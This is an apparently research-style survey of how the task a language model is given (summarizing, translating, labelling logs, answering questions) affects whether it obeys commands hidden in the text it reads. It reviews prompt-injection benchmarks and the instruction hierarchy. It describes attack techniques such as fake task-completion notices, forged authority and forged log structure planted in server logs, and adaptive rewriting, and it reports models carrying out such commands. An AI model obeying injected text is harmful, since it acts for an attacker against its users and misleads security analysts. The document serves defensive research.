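# Does the task a language model is given change whether it obeys commands hidden in the text it reads?

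## What an embedded command is, and how obedience to it is measured

People often give a large language model text that someone else wrote and ask it to translate a letter, summarize a report, label a customer's comment or answer a question from a web page. If the model can also operate software, which makes it an agent, they may ask it to go through their mail and act on it. The job that the user or developer sets is the *host task*, and the text the model reads to do it is the *embedded text*. Ordinary writing is full of requests, and an attacker can add more, so the embedded text often contains an *embedded command*, which is a sentence that reads as an instruction or a question. Models sometimes carry out an embedded command when the user only wanted it translated or summarized.

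A developer who has found that a model ignores planted commands when summarizing may want to use the same model to sort comments or send mail. The developer then needs to know whether the result holds for the new host task, or whether some tasks leave a model more susceptible than others. Defences raise a similar question, since one built to protect a summarizer might do nothing for an agent, or might protect it but make it useless. Both questions need careful wording because what counts as "obeying" a sentence depends on what the model should have done with it.

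### One sequence of tokens

Before the model processes anything, software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the email and the model's earlier output into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). OpenAI (2025) documents one layout for this sequence in its guide to the harmony response format, which its open-weight gpt-oss models use. Each message opens with a marker token and the name of a role, such as system, developer, user, assistant or a particular tool. Another marker introduces the content, and a last one closes the message. If an agent fetches the email with a mail tool, the email arrives as a tool message. If the user pastes it in after the words "translate this", it is part of the user's message, and there may be no marker between the request and the email.

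The markers label the text but do not change how the model can use it. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) explain in *ASIDE* that a conventional model has one embedding per token, a list of numbers that represents the token at the model's first layer. The word "forward" therefore gets the same numbers in the user's request as in a stranger's email. The model has to infer from context whether to act on the word or merely process it, a skill it learns imperfectly in training.

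Databases have a firmer defence against the same problem. Attackers once smuggled commands in the database language SQL through web forms, but programmers now use parameterised queries, which prevent the database from reading the contents of a form as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a similar cure for language models, because current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. Zverev and colleagues tried to build something like this boundary by applying a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, so that the model could tell data from instructions at the first layer. Averaged over several small open models, the success rate of attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on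 another. The defence helped, but the attacks that still worked suggest that marking tokens as data does not guarantee that a model will treat them as data.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how much role labels affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each label and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the label around a token from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. The model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct labels and at 83% with no labels. When they relabelled the whole conversation as user text, those passages still registered as reasoning at 85% and as user text at only 2%, so the wording had more effect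 than the label. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least role confusion to 70% where it found the most. This is a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that role labels determine who is giving the orders.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that uses an embedded command to make a model follow the attacker instead of the user. According to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, the data scientist Riley Goodside drew attention to the flaw in September 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison named it the next day. Goodside's example, one of the first public cases, was an app that translated English into French. The text to be translated included an instruction to ignore the app's directions and output a taunt, and the model obeyed. This injection was direct because the person typing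 was the attacker. In an indirect injection, the command is in a web page, résumé or email that the model reads on someone else's behalf.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) formally defined the attack in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. In their notation, *f* is the model, *s* is the instruction for the host task and *x* is the embedded text. The application returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), where ⊕ joins two strings end to end. The attacker cannot change *s*, but can replace *x* with an altered version, *x̃*, that contains an instruction for a different task, the *injected task*. The attack succeeds if *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*) accomplishes the injected task instead of the host task. In their running example, a hiring manager uses a model to check whether résumés show three years' experience with a programming library, and an applicant adds a line telling the model to answer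 yes.

Defining obedience as following the injected command "instead of" the assigned task is a little too narrow, because a model can do both. It can, for example, summarize an email faithfully and also send its attachment to a stranger. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore names a specific violation for each attack, such as giving a false starting time in an announcement or disclosing a private phone number, and counts a success when the injected instruction causes that violation, regardless of the rest of the answer. The wider definition matters for comparing tasks because a long answer or an agent's run can include both the assigned task and the injected one, while a one-word label cannot.

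An embedded command can also appear without an attacker. For example, a passage to be translated may contain a question, and the model may answer the question instead of translating it. This failure is called instructional distraction.

### The instruction hierarchy

Developers have mostly responded by ranking the sources of instructions. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed ranking system messages above user messages and user messages above third-party content, and they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking. Under their scheme, the model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is *aligned* with the higher-ranking ones and ignore it if it is *misaligned*. They argued that in a closed task such as summarization, embedded instructions are never aligned, so the model should summarize the text whatever it contains, whereas an open-ended assistant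 may encounter both aligned and misaligned instructions.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) express OpenAI's current version of the instruction hierarchy (system, developer, user, tool) as a procedure. It starts with the set *B*₀ of all possible responses and goes through the roles from the top down. *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that would satisfy the instructions of role *i*. If any response in *B*ᵢ₋₁ satisfies those instructions, the procedure keeps only the responses that do, so *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ. If none does, that role's instructions are ignored and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁.

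Read literally, this procedure would let a model obey embedded commands that it should ignore. Suppose a user asks for a translation of an email, and the email asks the reader to forward an invoice. The model can do both, so under this procedure it would also forward the invoice, provided that a sentence in an email counts as an instruction at all. Wallace and colleagues deal with this by treating merely unrelated instructions as misaligned. The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public statement of how its models ought to behave, goes further by giving quoted text, attachments and tool outputs no authority by default, though the user or developer may delegate some to them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives similar guidance. If a user shares an email containing instructions, the model should not follow them directly, but should take their presence into account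 when deciding how to act for the user.

### One sentence under five tasks

Take an email from a supplier that contains the line "Forward the attached invoice to the accounts office."

If the user wants the email in French, the line should appear in French, still as a request. In a similar training example from Wallace and colleagues, the model must list the main verbs in a passage that contains an instruction to become a greeting bot, and the correct output is the main verbs of that instruction. If the user wants a summary, the model should probably mention that the sender wants the invoice sent to accounts, since this may be the one thing in the email that the user has to act on. A model that left it out would avoid obeying the request but would write a bad summary.

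When a model is asked to label a message as spam or not, a command in the message is evidence. A request to forward an invoice is routine from a known supplier but suspicious from an unknown one, and the model should weigh the request without carrying it out. In a clearer example from OpenAI, a comment promoting a cryptocurrency includes a note to language models that the comment is not spam. The right label is still spam, and the note, if anything, counts against the comment.

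When the user asks a question about the email, the line matters only if it helps answer that question. For example, it is irrelevant to "When did the goods ship?" but is the whole answer to "What does the supplier want from me?"

A user who says "Deal with this email", by contrast, leaves the choice of action largely to the email, and may want the invoice forwarded. *Delegation* is how much of an agent's behaviour the user leaves to the embedded text, and here it is substantial but limited. For such cases, OpenAI advises following instructions that are clearly intended and low in risk, ignoring those that are clearly unrelated to the task, and asking when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. In one of its examples, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, and the page includes directions to disable two-factor authentication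 and give outsiders administrative access. The model should stop and check, even though the user authorized following the page. By the same reasoning, an agent might forward the invoice to an accounts office already in the user's address book, but ask first if the email supplied an unfamiliar address.

The same sentence is material to work on under four of the requests, but a partly authorized instruction under the last. A test that counted every forwarded invoice as a failure would therefore be wrong about the last request.

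### Attack success and utility

Researchers usually measure obedience by the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attacked cases in which the model carries out the embedded command. A second measure, *utility*, is how well the model does the host task, measured with or without an attack present. Each is hard to interpret without the other. For example, a filter that deletes every imperative sentence would bring the ASR on the supplier's email close to zero, but it would also ruin the translation.

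Utility also needs more than one measure, because training can improve a model on one and make it worse on another. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the hierarchy and tested it on harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones, counting a refusal as a failure. Its score rose from 0.79 to 1.00, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

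What counts as success depends on the form of the output. When the output is a one-word label, it can be impossible to tell obedience from ordinary error. Imagine a classifier that passes 8 of 100 spam messages without an attack, and 12 of 100 when each message contains an added request for a clean label. The raw ASR is 12%, but the request accounts for a net change of only 4 points. Gong and colleagues guard against this by excluding deviations that also occur in a run without the attack. Zverev and colleagues allow their models up to 1,024 tokens because short outputs tend to give a misleading picture of safety.

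Compliance is harder to measure in free text, where it can be partial or only apparent. If the test is whether an attacker's phrase appears in the output, a summary that reports the attempted attack will count as a success for the attacker, and so may a faithful translation. A human or model judge can distinguish these cases from real compliance, but will make some errors. Tool calls are easier to score because a log records whether the agent called the mail function and with what address, though evaluators must still decide whether an attempted call is enough or the call must succeed. A model without a mail tool can at most write that it has forwarded a message, so an ASR of zero for forwarding would not measure its resistance.

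### What a fair comparison holds constant

To learn whether the host task makes a difference, one would like to change the task and nothing else. With the same model and the same number of attempts, that means fixing six things:

- The embedded text. A command about invoices looks at home in a supplier's email and odd in a poem.
- The injected task, since a changed label and a leaked file may not be equally easy to bring about.
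- The position of the command, because a line at the very end of the text is also the last thing before the model's reply.
- The length of the input. One sentence can be half of a customer comment and a tiny part of a report.
- The prompt layout, including which role carries the host task and which carries the text.
- The test of success.

The choice of which message holds the instruction can by itself change results considerably. On TensorTrust, a collection of prompt-injection attacks, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5-Mini before the extra training resisted 86% of attacks when the instruction under attack was in the system message and 76% when it was in the developer message. Researchers who put their summarization instruction in one message and their classification instruction in the other could mistake that gap for an effect of the task.

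The measured rate of obedience also depends on the number of attempts. Gong and colleagues count a sample as broken if any of three attacks on it succeeds. If each attack had an independent 10% chance of success, the rate under that rule would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Comparing this with a single-attempt rate of 10% from another study would make one task look nearly three times as dangerous as the other.

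The test of success is the hardest of the six to keep constant, because the output changes with the task. One way to do so is to inject a command whose result looks the same under every host task, such as printing a set phrase or calling a tool that is always available. This makes the rates comparable, but only for conspicuous commands that fit none of the tasks. If the task is "Deal with this email", the command must also be one that the user would clearly not have wanted, such as sending the invoice to a stranger, or the test will penalize the agent for doing its job.

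## Experiments that change the task and compare attack success

The simplest way to test whether the host task matters is to give one model several tasks, attack it the same way during each, and compare the success rates. Researchers have run such experiments since 2023, and their results appear to conflict. In the broadest experiment, the host task made almost no difference. In a more recent one, a single model obeyed the same kind of injection in 10% of cases on one task and 92% on two others. Differences in attack strength, text length and the definition of success explain much of the disagreement.

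### Seven host tasks crossed with seven injected tasks

Liu and colleagues ran the widest experiment, in the 2023 paper where they defined prompt injection. They chose seven language tasks: judging whether two sentences are equivalent, correcting grammar, detecting hateful messages, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment, detecting spam, and summarizing a text in at most ten words. Each task served as both a host task and an injected task, which gives 49 combinations. They sampled 100 pairs of host and injected texts for each combination and repeated the experiment on ten models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Those models are long out of date, so the success rates are only of historical interest, but the problems of interpreting them still apply today.

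Most of the results come from a "combined" attack. After the host text, the attacker adds a false notice that the host task is complete, an order to disregard earlier instructions, and then the injected task with its own text.

Because every injected task here has a correct answer, Liu and colleagues could score how well the model carried it out. Let *s*ₑ be the injected instruction, *x*ₑ the text it applies to and *y*ₑ the correct answer. As before, *s* is the host instruction, *x̃* the altered host text and *f* the model. Their *attack success value* (ASV) is the average of

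*M*(*f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*), *y*ₑ),

where *M* is the usual quality measure for the injected task. For a label, *M* is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a summary or a corrected sentence, it is a score between 0 and 1 for overlap with a reference text. A model that obeys the attacker but is bad at the injected task will therefore get a low ASV. To allow for this, they also computed a *matching rate* (MR), the average of

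*M*(*f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*), *f*(*s*ₑ ⊕ *x*ₑ)),

which compares the attacked model's output with the same model's output when it receives the injected task directly.

The scores below are averages over the ten models. Each host task's score is also averaged over the seven injected tasks, and each injected task's score is averaged over the host tasks.

| Task | ASV as host task | MR as host task | ASV as injected task | MR as injected task |
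|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence equivalence | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Grammar correction | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Hate detection | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Spam detection | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Summarization | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

Attack success (ASV) varies by 0.05 across host tasks and by 0.55 across injected tasks, so it seems to depend heavily on the task the attacker injects and hardly at all on the one the user assigns.

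However, much of that 0.55 comes from the scoring. When GPT-4 summarized texts with no attack present, its overlap score was only 0.41. When summarization was the injected task, its ASV was between 0.38 and 0.42, depending on the host task. The low ASV for summarization therefore reflects a harsh overlap measure, since GPT-4 was obeying about as fully as that measure can show. MR removes some of this distortion, and its range is 0.23 across injected tasks and 0.04 across host tasks. Even the 0.23 is probably too large, because two acceptable summaries of the same text seldom use the same words. The injected task still matters more than the host task, but by less than the ASV column suggests.

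The similar results across host tasks also deserve some suspicion, because the combined attack may have been too strong against an undefended prompt to show how the tasks differed. On GPT-4, MR was between 0.85 and 0.88 for every host task, but the host task did matter once Liu and colleagues added simple defences to the prompt. A warning to follow the original instruction regardless of what malicious users might try reduced ASV from 0.74 to 0.13 when the host task was hate detection, but only from 0.75 to 0.73 when it was summarization. Enclosing the text in quotation marks reduced ASV to 0.39 for hate detection and 0.72 for summarization, and repeating the instruction after the text reduced it to 0.36 and 0.70.

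Some combinations in the grid also behave quite differently from the averages. When spam detection was both the host task and the injected task, Liu and colleagues always used a spam message as the host text and a harmless one as the injected text, so the attack succeeded only if the model labelled the injected message instead of the host message. Llama-2-13b-chat did so in 4% of cases, although it carried out the same injected task in 50% to 81% of cases under the other six host tasks. GPT-4 did so in 95% of cases. Llama-2-13b-chat, the weaker model, may have kept labelling the first message it saw.

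All seven host tasks used short texts, such as text messages and single sentences, so the injection could easily be as long as the text around it. This is usually not the case when people ask for a summary of a document or an answer from it.

### Summaries and questions in BIPIA

In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2025) did find a difference between host tasks, on models of about the same generation. Their benchmark, BIPIA, has four tasks on ordinary text: answering questions about emails, about news pages and about tables, and summarizing news articles. They inserted the same 75 malicious instructions at the beginning, middle and end of the texts for all four tasks. Some instructions were unrelated to the host task, some were meant to distort the answer, and some were meant to achieve a specific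 harmful aim.

Averaged over 25 models, the attack success rate was 19.7% for summarization, against 7.3% for questions about emails, 6.2% for questions about web pages and 7.7% for questions about tables. Summarization had the highest rate on every model, a pattern very unlikely to be due to chance. But all the models read the same texts in the same prompts, so any peculiarity of those materials would have affected all 25 results.

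The size of the gap depended heavily on the model. WizardLM-70B, an open model based on Llama 2, obeyed hidden commands in 18% of summaries and only 0.5% of answers about web pages. GPT-4, the most capable model in the test, obeyed them in 39% of summaries, 35% of answers about tables, 28% of answers about web pages and 15% of answers about emails. Its rate for tables was only 4 points below its rate for summaries but 20 points above its rate for emails. On these figures, the risk in question answering depends on the kind of text the model is asked about.

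Yi and colleagues suspect that prompt layout caused the gap between summarization and the three question-answering tasks, since a question followed the text in those three tasks and nothing followed it in summarization. Text length does not explain the ranking. The web pages were about a third longer on average than the summarization articles, and the emails were much shorter than either, yet questions about web pages and emails had similarly low average attack success rates.

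On BIPIA's fifth task, answering questions about faulty code, the average ASR was 24.1%. These attacks asked for malicious code instead of malicious text, so the figure doesn't show whether code questions are riskier than summaries.

### Short and long texts in PIArena

Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, tested a wider range of tasks on a newer model, the small open-weight Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Their 13 datasets cover question answering, information extraction, summarization, finding a passage and completing code. Some datasets provide a short text, some a set of retrieved passages, and some a very long document in which the injection is a tiny fraction of the input.

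Earlier benchmarks often used arbitrary injected tasks, such as naming the longest river. Geng and colleagues replaced these with four aims that a real attacker might have: inserting a phishing link, advertising something, falsely telling users that their access has expired, or imitating a system failure. Each aim made up a quarter of the attacks on every dataset. A language model wrote each injected task to suit the user's request and the document, and another model judged whether the answer carried it out. Geng and colleagues checked 100 random judgements by hand and agreed with 98.

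They tried three attacks on the undefended model. The plain attack is the injected task with no added persuasion. The combined attack comes from Liu and colleagues. The adaptive attack repeatedly rewrites the injection based on the results of earlier attempts.

| Host task (dataset) | Plain | Combined | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Short text* | | | |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD v2) | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
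| Questions about a passage (Dolly) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Information extraction (Dolly) | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Summarization (Dolly) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| *Retrieved passages* | | | |
| Questions (Natural Questions) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Questions (MS MARCO) | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Questions (HotpotQA) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| *Long context* | | | |
| Questions (HotpotQA, long version) | 0.14 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
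| Questions about research papers (Qasper) | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Finding a passage (PassageRetrieval) | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Summarizing government reports (GovReport) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Summarizing several news articles (Multi-News) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Code completion (LCC) | 0.32 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

On short texts, the host task makes little difference. Under the plain attack, Qwen3-4B obeyed the hidden command in 92% of summaries and 92% of answers to questions in the Dolly dataset, and only slightly less often in information extraction. Liu and colleagues also found little difference between tasks on short texts.

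On long texts, the model obeyed the hidden command in 80% to 85% of summaries, but in only 10% to 17% of cases when it had to answer a question or find a passage. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source, the rate was 50% with a handful of retrieved passages and 14% with a long context. Dilution of the injection by extra text does not seem enough to explain this drop, because it should also have protected the summaries of government reports, where the rate was 85%. Length seems to protect the model when it is looking for something specific, but to do little when it has to take in the whole document.

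That is only an interpretation of the pattern, because the documents change along with the task. Some are government reports and others are research papers, and the injected tasks also differ because a model wrote each one to fit its document. The length of the answer may also matter. A question about a long document may need only a few words in reply, whereas a summary has room for an advertisement. But the questions in SQuAD also have short answers, and the rate there was 86%, so answer length does not fully explain the pattern.

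The utility scores help show how often the model obeyed the attacker and still did the user's task. Under the plain attack on SQuAD, the model did the injected task in 86% of cases and scored 0.56 for answering the question. If the judge marked each answer either right or wrong, the model must have done both tasks correctly in at least 42% of cases. For questions in Dolly, where the figures were 92% and 0.69, it must have done both in at least 61%.

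Under the adaptive attack, the tasks barely differ, and attack success is between 0.95 and 1.00 on all of them. This is partly because the attacker gets many attempts and needs only one success. An attacking model rewrites the injection using ten strategies and tries the versions. If they all fail, it keeps revising them, making the wording less noticeable if a defence caught it and more forceful if the model ignored it. The low rates for long-document questions are therefore a fair guide to what happens when an attacker plants one text without testing it, but an attacker who can keep testing against the same system will succeed on nearly any of these tasks.

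The breakdown by task comes from one 4-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues tested nine other models only on SQuAD, where the plain attack succeeded in 31% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70% on GPT-5 and 92% on GPT-4o. A model's training can evidently shift the success rate on a single task by about 60 percentage points. Researchers would need to run all 13 tasks on a stronger model to learn whether training shifts the rate equally across tasks or changes their ranking.

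### The same kind of security log under three tasks

The three experiments so far all changed the documents along with the task. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, came closer to changing only the task. Security teams increasingly use language models to read their server and network logs. Servers log text that visitors supply, such as the address they requested or the username they tried, so an attacker can leave a message for the model in the same entry that records the intrusion.

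Pandey and Bhujang generated logs from a common set of templates and gave them to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini under three host tasks. The model had to label each entry as malicious or benign, summarize the incident, or recommend a response. Each condition had 200 logs, 120 of them malicious, and each malicious log contained an injection in one randomly chosen field. All the injections were meant to make the entry look harmless. The four types were a direct order to ignore instructions, a forged claim of authority, forged structure that imitates the end of the log followed by an official verdict, and a command disguised as encoded text.

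Two of the types of hidden command had almost no effect. The pseudo-encoded command never worked. The direct order never changed a label, and with the simplest prompt it succeeded in 7% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. Pandey and Bhujang had built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings, and it predicted that the direct order would change 92% of labels. That gap is a good reason to treat success rates from 2023 as out of date.

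The other two types were effective, and each worked better on different tasks. The table gives their success rates under four prompts. The bare prompt gives the model a role and the raw log. The tagged prompt marks each field and labels its contents as untrusted data. The filtered prompt also removes suspicious keywords, and the templated prompt keeps the tags but restricts the output to one of a few fixed forms.

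| Injection and prompt | Label | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged authority, bare | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Forged authority, tagged | 15% | 44% | 11% |
| Forged authority, filtered | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Forged authority, templated | 33% | 24% | 20% |
| Forged structure, bare | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Forged structure, tagged | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Forged structure, filtered | 22% | 27% | 8% |
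| Forged structure, templated | 16% | 38% | 10% |

With the bare prompt, forged structure worked on 96% of summaries and 17% of labels, while forged authority worked on 49% of summaries and 68% of labels. With 120 logs in each group, the 19-point difference for forged authority has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is unlikely to be noise. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that summarization is the most vulnerable task. Averaged over their four attacks, the success rate was 38% for summarization and 21% for each of the other tasks. That ranking depends on the choice of attacks, since labelling would have ranked as the most vulnerable if they had tested only forged authority with a bare prompt.

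The prompt can also reverse which task is riskier. Adding tags and a warning reduced the success rate of forged authority from 68% to 15% on labels, but only from 49% to 44% on summaries. Summaries were then riskier by 29 points, though the model, kind of log and type of injection were the same.

The comparison between the two tasks depends heavily on how success was defined. An injection into the labelling task succeeded only if the model called a malicious entry benign. The test for summaries was broader, and an injection succeeded if the model accepted the injected instruction, left out the attack, or reached a benign conclusion that the log contradicted. If only explicit benign labels counted, forged structure with the bare prompt would have succeeded in none of the summaries instead of 96%, and forged authority in 7% instead of 49%. Labelling would then be the riskier task for both attacks.

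The broader test is still the more sensible one, because a summary that never mentions the intrusion misleads a security analyst whether or not the word "benign" appears. The pseudo-encoded command provides a rough check on whether gpt-4o-mini leaves out intrusions anyway. That command had no effect on the model, and none of the 120 summaries in that condition failed the broad test, so the test does not seem to be picking up ordinary bad summaries. The narrow count may be unreliable. Pandey and Bhujang report no explicit benign labels for forged structure under any prompt, yet the summary they present as a typical success for that attack states that the entry "has been classified as benign".

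The templated prompt allows a more even comparison because it removes free text from all three tasks. The model summarizes by choosing between fixed templates that lean towards a benign or a malicious reading, so success means much the same thing for each task. With this prompt, forged structure worked on 38% of summaries and 16% of labels, compared with 75% and 17% when the prompt had tags but allowed free output. The gap therefore shrinks from 58 points to 22, with a margin of error of about 11, when the model can no longer write prose. Forged authority worked on 24% of summaries and 33% of labels, but that difference is within the margin of error. Of the comparisons so far, this one comes closest to changing only the task, and it supports a modest effect of the task for one type of injection.

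In this condition, the success of forged authority in the labelling task rose from 15% to 33%, which is puzzling because the templates should have changed little. According to the paper, the condition uses the tagged prompt and applies the templates after the model has responded, and in the labelling task the response was already a label. Pandey and Bhujang attribute the rise to the narrower choice of answers. They may be right, but forcing answers into templates could also have turned some unclear ones into "benign".

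All of these results come from one model, gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, reading synthetic logs. The differences between tasks are large enough to be real for that model. But the ranking of tasks changes readily with the prompt, so it could easily be different on another model.

### Translation, reading comprehension and the wording of the prompt

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, varied the prompt more systematically. They compared sentiment classification, translation, summarization and reading comprehension on six open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For each task they wrote six prompts of increasing strength, from a bare instruction to one that repeats the task after the text and adds an explicit safety statement.

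Qin and colleagues measured robustness indirectly, using the model's attention. As a model processes its input, each attention head distributes weight over the earlier tokens. The researchers recorded how much weight went to the instruction and how much to the data, then trained a classifier on these proportions to predict whether the model would obey the injection. A prompt's robustness score is 1 minus the average predicted probability of obedience, or roughly the share of attacks that fail. Across all 144 combinations of model, task and prompt, the score's rank correlation with the measured ASR was −0.99.

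Reading comprehension was the most robust task, with an average score of 0.62 under the bare prompt and 0.83 under the strongest. Translation was the least robust, with scores of 0.27 and 0.49. Models were more exposed when translating under the strongest prompt than when doing reading comprehension under the bare one. The gap between the two tasks was about 0.35 under both prompts.

The prompt could matter even more than this within a single task. When Qwen3-8B classified sentiment, 178 of 500 attacks succeeded under the bare prompt. Moving the instruction into a separate role raised the number to 265, and the two strongest prompts reduced it to zero, a range of more than 50 percentage points.

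The comparison between tasks has two weaknesses. The texts for reading comprehension and summarization were longer than those for the other tasks, so the documents again changed along with the task. And the low score for translation is convincing only to the extent that the scoring rules distinguish translating a command from obeying it, because Qin and colleagues suggest that models asked to transform a text faithfully are more likely to "propagate or act on" its instructions.

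Qin and colleagues' result for reading comprehension also differs from PIArena's. Answering questions about a passage was the safest of their four tasks, but in PIArena the same kind of task, on SQuAD, had an ASR of 86%, close to the highest in the table. The two experiments used different models, injected tasks and tests of success, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. It seems unwise to call reading comprehension a safe task based on either experiment.

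### SEP, a benchmark that averages over tasks

A benchmark from 2024 contains much of what a better comparison would need. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, set out to measure how well a model distinguishes text it should act on from text it should only process. They define the *separation score* of a model *g* as

sep(*g*) = E[*D*(*g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*))].

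Here *s* is the host instruction, *d* is the data and *x* is a short extra request, called a probe. The first argument of *g* holds instructions and the second holds data. *D* measures how different two output distributions are, and E is the average over many combinations of instruction, data and probe. A model that behaves the same way whether the probe appears with the instructions or with the data scores zero.

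Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues use probes with a one-word answer that would rarely appear by chance. In one example, the model must classify the sentiment of a comment about a product launch, and the comment ends by asking for the name of a group of crows. If the output contains "murder", the model has answered the request. The practical score is the share of probes whose answer is missing from the output when the probe is in the data, counting only probes the model answers when they are among the instructions. This keeps a model from scoring well merely because it doesn't know the answers.

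The SEP dataset from Zverev and colleagues has 9,160 items covering 30 host tasks, ten each from information processing, content creation and analysis. Its 100 probes are handwritten, and each is placed at random at the beginning or the end of the text. In the main results, they average all the tasks into one score per model. The definition itself averages over *s*, because they wanted to measure a property of the model, not of its current task. With instructions in the system message and data in the user message, GPT-4 scored 20.8%, GPT-3.5 56.6% and the small Gemma-2B 73.2%. A better prompt raised GPT-4 to 95.3%. These models are old, but the difficulty has persisted in small ones. Geng and colleagues ran SEP on Qwen3-4B and measured an attack success rate of 72%.

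Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models score higher because they have trouble doing two things at once. In the example about crows, GPT-4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 both classified the sentiment correctly and then gave the word for a group of crows.

Unlike the other experiments, SEP draws on one pool of probes for all its host tasks and applies one test of success throughout. The dataset also records the category of each task, so anyone with a model's outputs could calculate separate scores. If the items are spread evenly, there are about 300 per task. The margin of error would then be about 6 points for each task and much smaller for each of the three categories. The texts would still differ between tasks, because GPT-4 wrote them to suit each one. The probes are also stray, harmless questions, so the result might not hold for a forged verdict or an advertisement.

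## Ordinary questions inside text to be translated or rewritten

A language model asked to translate English maths problems into Chinese may solve them instead, even though no attacker has altered them. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) coined the term "instructional distraction" for this in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*. They distinguish it from a conflict between instructions of different rank, because the user has given only one instruction and everything else is material to work on.

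SEP's stray questions, such as the one about crows, had nothing to do with the text around them, so a model could have skipped them, but it cannot skip a maths problem that is itself the text to be translated.

### Four tasks and five kinds of text

Hwang and colleagues built a benchmark, DIM-Bench, from four host tasks and five kinds of text. The tasks are paraphrasing, proofreading, translation and changing a text's style, for example to a formal or dramatic tone. The texts are multiple-choice reasoning questions, requests for computer code, maths problems, story summaries followed by a question about the plot, and "bias" items. A bias item describes a short scene and then asks a multiple-choice question, such as which of two people is lazy.

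Each of the 20 combinations has 100 items. Hwang and colleagues tested six models on them, all from 2024 or earlier, and used the labels "Instruction:" and "Input:" to mark where the instruction ended and the input began. GPT-4o judged each output by answering two or three yes-or-no questions. For a translated reasoning question, it checked whether the output was in the right language, was still a multiple-choice question and had kept all its options. An output counted as correct only if it passed every check.

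The table shows accuracy averaged over the six models.

| Kind of text | Style transfer | Rewriting | Proofreading | Translation | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story with a question | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.051 |
| Bias item | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.208 |
| Reasoning question | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.493 |
| Code request | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.612 |
| Maths problem | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.738 |
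| All texts | 0.301 | 0.397 | 0.458 | 0.526 | |

The kind of text made about three times as much difference as the host task. Average accuracy varied by 0.69 across kinds of text and by 0.23 across tasks. The effect of the task was fairly consistent across models, though. Translation had the highest average on five of the six models, and style transfer had the lowest on five.

Whether proofreading or rewriting was harder depended on the text. GPT-4o correctly proofread 80% of reasoning questions and correctly rewrote 56%, but for code requests the figures were 47% and 89%. In one failure, the user asked GPT-4o to proofread a request for a function that reformats dates, and it wrote the function instead.

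Hwang and colleagues conclude that models are especially prone to distraction when the text is in the form of a question. That fits the results for the stories and the bias items, but maths problems usually end with a question too, and they had the highest accuracy. Length doesn't explain the gap, since the bias items and maths problems both averaged around 100 tokens or fewer. The system prompt's instruction to be concise and add no explanation may have contributed, though nobody has tested this. A model can answer a multiple-choice question with one letter, while a maths problem usually takes some working out.

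### What the low scores measure

An output can fail these checks without answering anything. One style instruction asks for a direct and concise tone, which might lead a model to drop the multiple-choice options. Another asks for an emotional and dramatic tone, which might lead it to add details. For maths problems and code requests, the judge failed any output that added information. Hwang and colleagues report no comparison with text that contains no question, so it is hard to say how much of the low score for style transfer is due to distraction.

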